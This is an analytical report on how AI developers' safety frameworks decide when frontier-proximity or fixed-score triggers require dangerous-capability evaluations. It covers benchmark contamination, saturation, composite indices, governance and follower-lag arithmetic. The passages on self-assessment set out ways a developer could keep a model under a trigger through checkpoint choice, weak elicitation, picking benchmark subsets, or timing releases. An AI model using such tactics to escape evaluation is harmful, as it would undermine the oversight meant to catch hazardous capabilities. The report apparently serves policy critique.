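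Even the mix of websites that the problems come from can change a borderline result. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems, 40% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones. Based on the number of problems at each difficulty that Jain and colleagues list for their main task, it would score 50.4% on the LeetCode problems and 48.4% on the AtCoder problems, which include a larger share of hard ones.

Fixing the window in the policy would remove some of this freedom, but old problems end up in training data. Nous Research trained NousCoder partly on LiveCodeBench problems from before 31 July 2024. That was fair, because Nous Research tested the model only on later problems, but NousCoder's score on the April to June 2024 window couldn't be meaningfully compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 48.8%. Moving the window forward avoids this, but then models are compared on different questions.

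The best benchmark settings for research may not be the best for a safety trigger. Researchers who want a fair ranking exclude contaminated problems and count single attempts. Someone misusing a model can retry until the program works, which is a reason to count several attempts. Contamination inflates scores, so a company using a fixed-score trigger would test for dangerous capabilities too early, which is a less serious mistake than testing too late.

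### Training compute and the sixfold rule

Naver's rule for its frontier tier called for an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. A sixfold increase in performance is hard to define. On a benchmark that ends at 100%, a model that already scores 20% cannot improve sixfold, while one that goes from 2% to 12% has done so and may still be of little use. Naver noted that performance usually rises with a system's size, so "the amount of computing can serve as an indicator". Computing has no such ceiling, and a developer knows how much it has used.

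This reading leaves open which compute counts. It could be the amount used in the latest training run, the total used for the model, including later fine-tuning, or "effective" compute, which also counts gains from more efficient training methods. A developer that doubled its compute and made its methods three times as efficient would increase its effective compute sixfold but its actual compute only twofold.

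The quarterly date would normally have come before the sixfold increase. If computing grows by a factor of g each year, a sixfold increase takes ln 6 / ln g years. At assumed growth rates of threefold, fivefold and tenfold a year, that is about 20, 13 and nine months. Steady growth would reach sixfold within three months only if computing increased by a factor of 6⁴, or 1,296, in a year. If each evaluation also reset the baseline, a developer whose computing grew fivefold a year would have reached only about 1.5 times the baseline when the next evaluation fell due.

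Developers do not grow this smoothly, however, and the sixfold rule was useful for sudden jumps. A company might train one large model, work on products for a year, and then train a second with ten times the computing power. If that run ended two weeks after a quarterly evaluation, the rule would bring the next evaluation forward by about ten weeks, possibly to before the model's release.

A trigger based only on training compute would miss improvements that need little extra training. The four days of training behind NousCoder almost certainly added only a small fraction to the compute already used to train Qwen3-14B, and letting the model write longer answers added no training. METR's template addresses this by requiring a full evaluation at least every six months, as well as after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Naver's quarterly schedule would have served the same purpose.

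Naver could also have set the threshold for its frontier tier by computing power, for instance at one tenth of the amount used to train the largest known model. It would then have had to estimate how much its competitors used, because they don't have to disclose it.

### Benchmarks for biology and hacking

G42's preliminary tests relate more directly to the dangers. Its framework does not name the open-source benchmarks it would use, but several exist. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of the tests that AI companies report, includes WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with weapons; BioLP-Bench, which covers laboratory protocols; and a text-only version of VCT, a virology test. It also lists CyberGym, a hacking test in which a model has to crash programs by exploiting previously discovered flaws.

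METR's template gives reference scores for some of these tests. On ProtocolQA, another set of questions about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. On BioLP-Bench, the average expert scored 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. METR suggests setting thresholds well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models, because such benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". Cohere's objection applies here too, since a written test covers few of the steps in an attack.

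Newer models outscore human experts on part of this scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026), a study from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, puts the best model's score on WMDP's biology questions at 87.5%, against 60.5% for experts in the field. In chemistry the figures are 80.9% and 43.3%. The study attributes this mainly to the models' breadth of recall, since the test covers a whole subject and a human specialist knows only part of it. A high WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A low score would be better evidence that it is safe, because a model that lacks the basic facts is unlikely to guide anyone through the work, but few recent models score low. If G42 ruled out danger only for models that score no higher than experts on WMDP, nearly every modern model would need an in-depth evaluation, unless the cleared-model presumption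 applied.

Hacking benchmarks have also become saturated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturated CyberGym and Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Many early comparisons used nearly saturated tests, which made it hard to tell that the model was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks. The difference became clear on newer, harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. For finding new flaws in source code, Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark. The highest achievable score on a test can also be well below 100%. About 5% of CyberGym's problems are described too vaguely to solve properly, and ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the attack the test requires.

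Saturation weakens the presumption because safe and dangerous models end up with nearly the same scores. Suppose testers have cleared a model that scores 86% on an old hacking benchmark and found that another, at 88%, can break into well-defended networks. A G42 model at 85% would qualify for the presumption, although the benchmark barely distinguishes the three models.

Contamination can bias the comparison in either direction. If G42's own model has seen the questions, its score rises and the presumption becomes harder to use, which errs on the side of caution. If the cleared outside model has seen them, G42's model looks weaker by comparison than it is and may not be examined further. Differences in method can also make G42's model look too weak. METR's figure for GPT-4o on ProtocolQA uses the most common answer among 32 attempts. If G42 asked its own model each question once and compared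 the results with that figure, it would probably understate its model's relative ability. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens can also score low even if it has the knowledge, and an attacker may be able to get round the refusals.

G42's presumption uses a general method that the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. In the Forum's example, a developer checks whether a new model scores "consistently lower" on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release. "Consistently" implies that several tests agree, which offers some protection if one of them is contaminated or saturated. G42's clause has no such wording, but it sets a stricter standard for the comparison model than being safe enough to release.

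G42 says it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, which could correct another error. A model trained mainly on Arabic might understand a laboratory protocol well but lose points on an English test because of the language. Suppose it scores 50% in English and 62% on an Arabic translation, and the cleared model scores 55% in English. Based on the English scores alone, G42 could presume that its model is safe. To use the Arabic score properly, G42 would also need the cleared model's score on the same translation, since translating a test can make it easier or harder. Translated questions may also be less contaminated, because their exact wording is less likely to have appeared in training data. As with elicitation, though, a model already presumed safe might never take the Arabic test.

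According to the newspaper Aletihad, G42 has put the framework into practice with an X-Risks Leaderboard covering cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. A public table like this could supply the comparison scores that the presumption needs, but it could not show that any model in it was definitively safe, which would take an in-depth evaluation.

### Composite indices

A composite index avoids dependence on any one test. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which makes any single one a poor long-term measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for putting old and new benchmarks on a single scale, even when no model has taken all of them. Epoch AI applies this method to 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

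The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. For an invented benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, it predicts 27% for a model at 130, 73% at 150, 95% at 170 and 99% at 190. Moving from 130 to 150 adds 46 percentage points, but moving from 170 to 190 adds only four because the benchmark is nearly saturated. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions fit the known scores as closely as possible. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two.

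Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Only differences between models are meaningful, so a clause could use "within ten points of the leading model" as a trigger, but not "six times the index". Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. A model at 129.8 could cross a fixed threshold of 130 without any change to the model. A policy could address this by naming the edition of the index it uses. Epoch also requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general score.

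Merging benchmarks works because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models identically. Pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, correlated at least as strongly as pairs from the same field. This partly supports Magic's practice of using a coding score to decide when to prepare a biology test, since a model that is much better at programming is probably better at many other things.

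How far that support extends depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats this as an open question. The cause may be a general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, or large companies may work on every field before each release, for example by buying training data for each one. In the second case, the pattern might not hold for a company that concentrates on one field. Magic builds models for software engineering, so its coding scores could run well ahead of its models' knowledge of biology, and the 50% mark would then trigger testing earlier than the biological danger requires. If a company concentrated on biology instead, a coding threshold might trigger testing too late or never.

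A general index has the same weakness. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field. If a developer behind the frontier trained a middling model on virology until it matched the leaders there, and its mathematics and programming got slightly worse as a result, its general index would fall even though the model had become more dangerous. Correlations between individual benchmarks and the index already range from 0.46 to 0.96.

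According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. On an earlier version of that scale, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. An early version of the same model has a Cyber ECI score but no general ECI score, so a trigger that relied on the general index could not have been applied to it.

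Measuring capability on several scales instead of one improves predictions but requires more data. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's study used four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks carried out by agents, and older question-and-answer tests. Together they predicted scores the method had not seen much better than a single scale did. However, only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a result, and the researchers had to add assumptions to get the same four scales from repeated runs, such as that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. If a follower developer publishes only a handful of scores, most of them in programming, such a method has very little data from which to estimate its capability in biology. The developer would learn more by running the biology benchmarks directly.

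## Who takes the measurement and who declares the trigger met

For all of these measurements, the developer's own staff choose the settings, run the benchmark and pass the result to someone who can act on it.

### From score to decision

Magic has the shortest reporting route of the four developers. According to the policy text that METR reproduces, Magic's engineering team runs the coding benchmarks, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers". If the engineers see evidence that a model has exceeded a threshold, they must tell the company's leadership and board immediately. A designated staff member also sends the board a quarterly report on current benchmark scores and the policy's implementation. If the board relied on the quarterly report alone, it might not learn for up to three months that a model had exceeded a threshold.

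Magic's duty begins when the score passes 50%, without anyone having to declare the trigger met, so no executive can avoid it by declining to make a finding. In practice the engineers decide whether the trigger has been met, because the board knows only what they have measured. The board, which is told when the score crosses the threshold, can also change the threshold and the benchmarks after taking outside advice.

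Naver's 2024 framework described how the company handled AI risks in general. Its Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss possible risks, a risk management working group chose which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision. Naver did not specify who assigned a system to the frontier tier or who worked out whether its performance had increased sixfold. It also didn't require either finding to go to the board, so the working group could have settled the matter by not raising it.

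The Asia Business Daily reported that Naver's Future AI Center answered directly to the chief executive and was responsible both for advancing AI technology and for making it safer. Its head, Ha Jung-woo, also ran Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center. People in that position know the models well, but they also have a stake in releasing them. Under the 2026 framework, Naver has a dedicated AI Safety Center under the chief corporate responsibility officer, between the service teams and the board. This separates safety work from development more clearly, but the framework has no frontier tier, so nobody has to decide which models belong in one.

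G42 gave oversight to a Frontier AI Governance Board of four executives: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, who led it; Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; and Martin Edelman, general counsel. The board routinely reviews G42's most capable models for compliance and reports serious breaches to the company's Executive Leadership Committee. The passages METR quotes do not specify who runs the preliminary benchmarks or who applies the cleared-model presumption. A routine review might catch a mistaken presumption, but the board does not have to approve the presumption beforehand.

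When G42 published the framework, Jackson led the board and was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company behind the Jais language models, so the board would review his own company's work. Entrepreneur Middle East's *The 100 NRIs* (2026) reports that Ashish Koshy became Inception's chief executive in June 2025, which presumably ended the overlap. Jackson has since left G42 for a venture capital firm, according to Axios' *New VC job* (2026).

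By October 2025, G42 had changed this arrangement. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) assigns oversight to a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee. Staff first select "high-risk, edge, and frontier models" for independent testing and review. The Responsible AI team, with input from the committees, must sign off on a model before it goes live. But the report does not define a frontier model, so the staff's selection itself acts as a trigger. If nobody labels a model frontier, high-risk or sensitive, it goes only to the ordinary review committee.

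G42 also promises an annual external review, but its documents differ on the purpose. Under the framework, the reviewer checks whether the rules are adequate and how they compare with industry standards. In the press release and the transparency report, the purpose is to ensure compliance. The difference matters for the presumption because a reviewer could judge whether the rules are adequate without seeing a score, but would have reason to ask which cleared model G42 used if checking compliance. In October 2025, G42 still described these audits in the future tense.

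At Cohere, the modelling team runs the final tests and the chief scientist decides whether a product is ready, using authority delegated by the chief executive. They have to judge whether a model has declined significantly from earlier versions, but not how close it is to the frontier.

### Choices that can change the answer

A company can report a true score and still have had a good deal of control over it.

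The developer chooses which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to test. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text first and then train it further on particular skills such as programming. Magic's clause applies "at the end of a training run", but the quoted text leaves open whether each stage counts as a run. Suppose a model scores 41% after the first stage and 56% after the second. A company that tested after the first stage and regarded the second as product tuning could truthfully report 41%. Outsiders can find the higher score by testing the model once it is on sale, but they can't test a version that only staff use. A company could remove the doubt by stating that it tested the version it released, a detail that the Future of Life Institute already records in its survey.

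The score also depends on how hard the tester tries. Of the four companies, only G42 promises elicitation, so an engineer at Magic could comply with the quoted clause by giving the model one plain prompt per problem, without spending weeks building tools for it. OpenAI's framework, also quoted by METR, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A score of 49% would then mean that the model can solve at least 49% of the problems, which is weak evidence that its ability is below a 50% threshold. Outsiders with access to a released model can try harder and publish a better score, but they can rarely get a version with its refusals removed, so this check works better for programming than for biology.

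When a model is close to the trigger, the choice of benchmark version can decide by chance alone whether it scores above or below it. Suppose the 612 problems in the published LiveCodeBench benchmark were divided into three equally hard sets of 204. A model that would solve 52% of such problems in the long run has about a 31% chance of scoring 50% or less on any one set, and a 1 − 0.69³, or about 67%, chance of doing so on at least one of the three. A company that could choose the set after seeing the results could therefore keep such a model below the 50% trigger about two times out of three. Magic's board has to approve a new benchmark, but perhaps not another release of the same one. To check the score, an outsider would need to know the release, the dates of the problems, the number of attempts and the settings. Outsiders can't check scores on Magic's private benchmarks unless Magic shares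 the questions.

For G42, the choice of comparison model can matter more than any of this. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the best score on the cyberattack part of WMDP rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in one year. At the start of that year, a G42 model scoring 75 would have beaten every model in the comparison, so G42 could not have used any of them to presume its own model safe. By the end of the year, at least one model scored higher. If testers had found no dangerous hacking capability in that model, G42 could have presumed its own unchanged model safe, at least on that test.

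If G42 named the comparison model and the benchmarks, anyone with access to both models could repeat the comparison. This is easiest when the comparison model's weights are public. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a METR template based on the European code of practice, uses such a comparison for a different purpose, waiving certain protections for unreleased weights if a model is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market.

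The hardest judgement is whether the outside model was "definitively below the capability threshold". The clause does not specify who must have reached that conclusion, which could be the model's maker, a government institute, or G42 itself after reading someone else's results. Other developers test against their own thresholds, which differ from G42's. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, the first threshold for biological weapons concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model below it would probably also fall short of enabling someone with only introductory biology experience, which is one part of G42's threshold. The other part covers help with designing novel weapons, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about that, so someone at G42 would have to decide whether the outside result was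 enough.

"Definitively" is also a high standard. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, a warning level below its red lines. It added that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and in-depth assessment. These models may still be below G42's threshold, which is not the same as the yellow zone, but the finding suggests that few models have been tested well enough for anyone to be definite. Leading developers often publish at least a summary of their evaluations, so if G42 cited the one it relied on, readers could judge whether the result was definitive.

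### Self-assessment and its incentives

A company has good reasons to do its own testing. Only the developer has the unreleased checkpoints, the versions that don't refuse requests and the records of training compute. Magic's 50% trigger applies before a model is public, when outsiders would need special permission to test it. In-depth evaluations require money and specialists' time, and publishing their details could help an attacker or reveal commercial secrets.

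These reasons are much stronger for the in-depth evaluation than for the trigger. LiveCodeBench is cheap to run, its questions are public, and publishing a score on it would not help anyone make a pathogen. A company could keep its biology tests confidential and still publish its coding score along with the checkpoint and settings. The only remaining reason for secrecy would be to hide how good an unreleased model is, and most of the value of hiding that would disappear at launch.

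Magic has promised to halt development if its evaluations are not ready, so engineers who report a score above 50% may be stopping their own project. This can affect the outcome even if nobody lies. Engineers who get 51% have a reason to look for contaminated problems and remove them, but they have little reason to look for a tool that would have helped the model if they get 49%.

Marketing, by contrast, gives companies a reason to report high scores, because they help sell models. Naver called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model while promoting it, and that label supported stricter treatment under Naver's own tiers. Outsiders can compare the score a company advertises with the one it uses for its safety rules and ask about any gap. This doesn't work for biology and hacking, because most companies wouldn't want to advertise a high score on a hazard test.

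Staff may also report a skewed test. G42's employees and partners can raise concerns about AI development on an anonymous hotline run by an outside firm. California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees of frontier developers who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public, but choosing a benchmark release that suits the developer would be unlikely to count as such a danger.

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, the company ran its own tests and promised to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it had followed its main procedures. The reviewer would not have judged whether the results were right. A procedural review would still catch many problems in how staff measured a proximity trigger, because the reviewer could see from the test logs which checkpoint they used, how many attempts they allowed, and whether they had run other versions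 of the benchmark first.

### Outside bodies that could judge

Several organisations already measure roughly how far released models trail the frontier. Epoch AI can place a model on its capabilities index, and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs its own tests on models from many developers. These measurements would usually come too late for the first model that crosses a threshold, because Magic's duties begin before public deployment, but they could show that the company's next model needs attention.

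G42's presumption requires comparing models on hazard benchmarks, which general rankings mostly lack. The monitoring project behind *10 key insights* publishes such comparisons for many models, and found that open-weight models generally matched proprietary ones but scored notably lower on biological risks. G42's own X-Risks Leaderboard uses a test suite from Inception, so it is a poor independent check on Inception's models.

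National institutes are better placed to decide whether a model is definitively below a threshold. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute draws on the institute's tests of more than 30 frontier systems, and compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. The institute has no model of its own to sell. However, it focuses on the most advanced systems, so it may never test a follower developer's model, which everyone assumes is behind.

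Cohere has the most open arrangement of the four. It submits its public models to public benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, and names the American standards agency NIST among the outsiders that may take part in its own exercises. Naver now seeks advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and lists South Korea's AI Safety Institute as a partner, but describes that partnership as joining discussions and sharing experience. Magic's engineers can choose to bring in advisers. None of the four appears to have asked an outside body to judge how close its models are to the frontier. If an outside body made that judgment unasked and disagreed with the company, the published rules would not require the company to accept the finding.

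## Whether a trigger can ever fire for a developer that stays behind

A frontier-proximity trigger may never take effect, even if a company measures its models honestly and accurately. A short calculation shows why, using only how fast the best models improve and how many months the company trails them.

### A follower with a constant lag

Let F(t) be the capability of the best model in the world at time t, and let it rise by r points a year. A follower developer with a lag of L years always has the capability that the frontier had L years earlier, F(t − L). The gap between them is

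F(t) − F(t − L) = rL.

A moving-frontier trigger with a margin of m points fires when the follower comes within m points of the best model. If the frontier improves at a constant rate r and the follower stays a constant time L behind, the gap between them is always rL points. The follower therefore meets the trigger from the start if rL ≤ m, and otherwise never meets it, however good its models become.

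Epoch AI's estimate for r is 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the slope of a straight line fitted to the 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026. The period begins with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch used data as of 1 September 2026, so the estimate leaves out Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index by November, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

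If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a company that stays a year behind always trails by 14 points. To come within five points, it would have to cut its lag to 5/14 of a year, or about 4.3 months. If the rate doubled, it would have to cut its lag to about 2.1 months. Faster progress therefore makes the trigger harder to reach, even though a company with a constant lag improves as fast as the leaders and so reaches dangerous capabilities sooner.

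Growth on the index has already sped up. Epoch puts it at only six points a year for the earlier, non-reasoning models, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a break in the trend on the index and on some other measures of capability. At six points a year, a company ten months behind the frontier was five points below it and would have met a five-point trigger. If the company were still ten months behind, it would now be almost 12 points below the frontier and would no longer meet the trigger, even though its models would be far more capable.

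Magic's moving trigger has no margin, because it applies only to models that exceed the frontier of coding performance. If a developer always stays even a week behind, this clause postpones testing forever, and only the separate 50% clause can impose a duty. Naver's 2024 frontier tier had much the same effect if "frontier" meant the best systems in the world.

### Fixed scores and the arrival of danger

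A fixed-score trigger, by contrast, fires when the follower passes the score, L years after the frontier did, and nothing competitors do afterwards can undo it.

If models become dangerous at some capability level D, the follower also reaches D exactly L years after the frontier did, whether or not any clause has triggered testing by then. A better model at another company does not reduce what the follower's model can do for an attacker.

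The table below follows an imaginary company that is always one year behind the frontier. The frontier stands at 150 in August 2025 and rises by 14 points a year, and models become dangerous at 164. The company has a fixed trigger at 150 and a moving trigger with a five-point margin. It can also presume its model is safe if the model scores below an outside model that evaluators have cleared. The strongest model they ever clear scores 157.

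| Date | Frontier | Follower | Gap | What changes for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 150 | 136 | 14 | Nothing |
| February 2026 | 157 | 143 | 14 | Nothing |
| August 2026 | 164 | 150 | 14 | It reaches the fixed score |
| February 2027 | 171 | 157 | 14 | It loses the cleared-model presumption |
| August 2027 | 178 | 164 | 14 | It reaches the danger level, and the moving trigger has still not fired |

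The fixed score gives this company a year's warning. The warning time is (D − S)/r, where S is the fixed score, D is the score at which a model becomes dangerous, and r is the rate of progress. It doesn't depend on the company's lag, so a company three years behind would get the same year of warning, only later. Faster progress shortens it, to six months if r doubles. The company also has to set S below D. A trigger at 170 would fire about five months after the model had become dangerous.

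A fixed score can therefore trigger testing too late, but a company whose models keep improving will eventually reach it. If its models stop improving before they reach a score set below D, they never become dangerous either. Magic's 50% mark was low enough that most followers have reached it by now. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench and scores 130 on Epoch's index. If 130 points correspond roughly to 50%, a company one year behind the frontier passed the mark around mid-2025, and a company two years behind around mid-2026.

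One METR template, *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, describes its light rules as suitable for models substantially behind "cutting-edge AI models or any hazardous AI models". A company that keeps improving can stay behind the cutting edge indefinitely, but once a hazardous model exists, the company will eventually catch up with it.

### How long a cleared-model presumption lasts

Under G42's rule, the company can presume its model safe until that model overtakes the strongest outside model that an evaluation has found definitively below the capability threshold. While the leaders' models are well short of the threshold, evaluators can clear each new one, so the strongest cleared model is the best model in the world. A company a year behind can therefore presume each of its own models safe. This does no harm if capability lies on a single scale, because a model weaker than a safe one is also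 safe.

The situation changes when evaluators can no longer clear the leaders' newest models. This should happen somewhat before those models reach the threshold, because "definitively" leaves room for error, which the table sets at seven points. From then on, the comparison model stays the same while the follower keeps improving. The follower loses the presumption in February 2027, a year after the frontier passed the same score and six months before the follower's own model becomes dangerous. G42's presumption then works like a fixed-score trigger, except that other organisations' evaluations set the score.

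However, a later clearance can extend the presumption. If a careful trial in early 2027 showed that a model scoring 161 was also definitively below the threshold, the company in the table would regain the presumption for another 3.4 months. Its warning time would shrink from six months to about two and a half. The shorter warning is reasonable if the trial was right, because the extra testing would have found nothing.

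A mistaken clearance can have a much worse effect. Suppose evaluators failed to bring out the full ability of the best model of February 2027 and cleared it at 171, although danger begins at 164. The follower could then keep presuming its own model safe until February 2028, six months after that model became dangerous. Every other company relying on the same comparison would make the same error. G42's clause has no procedure for withdrawing a clearance, though the company could hardly call a model definitively safe after a better test showed otherwise.

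The presumption could last indefinitely if the clause were reworded slightly to accept any comparison model already judged safe enough to release, as in the example from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer may reach that judgement because of a model's safeguards, even if its capabilities are dangerous. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold can be released once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If such models counted as comparisons, each new release by a leader would renew the presumption for every developer behind it. A follower could then release a dangerous model without the safeguards that had made the leader's model acceptable.

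*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises a related concern, that measuring risk relative to competitors could let companies collectively weaken their standards over time. G42's wording gives some protection against this, because safeguards do not put a model below a capability threshold. It also prevents one company from basing its presumption of safety on another's. If G42 has only presumed its model safe, another company with the same clause could not use that model as a comparison, because no evaluation has cleared it.

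### How far followers trail in practice

These results assume that a follower's lag stays constant. Most published estimates of that lag concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models come from large Chinese developers, so a smaller company may be further behind.

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points (90% confidence interval seven to 11) and four months. Its October 2025 averages were about seven points and three months.

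The figures for 2026 seem inconsistent with the formula, since four months at 14 points a year is only 4.7 points. Epoch's method explains most of the difference. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. That implies a gap of seven points, consistent with the measured gap.

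A lag of four months is just inside the 4.3-month limit for a five-point margin, while a lag of six months is well outside it. A clause that defined closeness in months could therefore apply to a model under one statistical test but not under another.

The measured lag also depends on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. It also notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, which would make the true gap larger. *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* redrew a chart of the lag using Epoch's index in place of another, and the curve changed meaningfully.

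Epoch's dated scores also make it possible to check individual developers. In the table below, each lag starts on the date when any model first matched or beat the follower's score.

| Model and developer | Release | Score | Points behind the frontier | Lag in months | Gap predicted by 14 × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral AI) | April 2026 | 142.5 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 19.1 |
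| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | 143.1 | 18.6 | 14.1 | 16.5 |
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | 150.2 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The formula predicts all four gaps to within about two points. None of these models would have met a five-point trigger, though Kimi K3 missed it by only 0.15 points, much less than the uncertainty in its score. Kimi K3 would have met the trigger before 9 June 2026, when the record was 161.7 and the gap would have been 4.4 points. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3. The real frontier rises in steps, so a company near the threshold could avoid a moving trigger by waiting a few weeks for a competitor's next release.

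Epoch's data contain no models from Magic, Naver, Cohere or G42, so nobody can read their gaps from the same table.

### When the lag changes

The French developer Mistral AI has fallen further behind the frontier over time. Mistral Large 2 was 2.5 points behind in July 2024, Mistral Medium 3 was 11.7 points behind in May 2025, and Mistral Medium 3.5 was 19.2 points behind in April 2026. A trigger covering models within five points of the frontier would have applied to the 2024 model but not to the 2026 model, even though the 2026 model scores 15 points higher than the 2024 one. A trigger that moves with the frontier can therefore lapse after it has fired, unless the policy makes the testing duty permanent once it begins.

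Lags can also shrink. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 trailed the frontier by six to ten months in hacking, but that those tested in 2026 trailed by four to seven. The strongest of the 2026 group was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

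The narrowing may not last. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

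If a follower's lag shrinks steadily, a moving trigger will eventually fire, but possibly very late. A company that starts 12 months behind and gains two months on the leaders every year needs almost four years to come within 4.3 months of them. With the frontier rising by 14 points a year, the company's models improve by 63 points in that time, because they are also catching up. Only 36 points separate the original GPT-4 of March 2023 from Claude Fable 5. The company could pass several danger levels on the way without having to test for them.

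Slower progress at the frontier would also narrow the gap. But a company a year behind would come within five points only if the frontier rose by no more than five points a year, which is slower than it rose before the first reasoning models.

A follower can also shorten its lag overnight by building on somebody else's open-weight model. Suppose the company in the earlier example replaces its own 143-point model with a downloaded one that scores 156. It passes the fixed score of 150 that day and, if it then improves at the usual rate, has about seven months of warning left instead of a year. If the downloaded model scored above 164, a fixed-score trigger would still fire but would give no warning, so the company would have to finish its evaluations before using the model. A five-point moving trigger would probably not fire, since even the best open-weight models have averaged eight points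 behind the frontier.

### When one scale is not enough

The calculation also assumes that a single scale measures everything that matters, which is untrue near the top of the field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch's general index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1, but scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 on software engineering alone. A Magic model with these scores would have ranked first overall, but it would not have fired Magic's moving trigger if the software engineering index were the measure of coding performance.

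A gap measured in hours can grow even while the follower's lag stays constant. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured how long human experts need for the hacking tasks that models can complete. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long. If the leader can do three-hour tasks and the follower 90-minute ones, the gap is an hour and a half. After another 5.7 months it is three hours, and it keeps doubling. A follower with a constant lag therefore gets further from meeting a margin stated in hours, but its distance from a margin stated as a ratio, such as half the leader's task length, doesn't change.

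Percentage scores have the opposite effect. Take an invented benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1 in the formula behind Epoch's index. A leader at 160 on the index scores 88% on the benchmark, and a follower 14 index points behind scores 65%. About 17 months later, the leader is at 180 and scores 98%, while the follower scores 93%. The follower is still 14 index points behind, but a trigger with a margin of five percentage points is about to fire because the benchmark has become too easy for both models.

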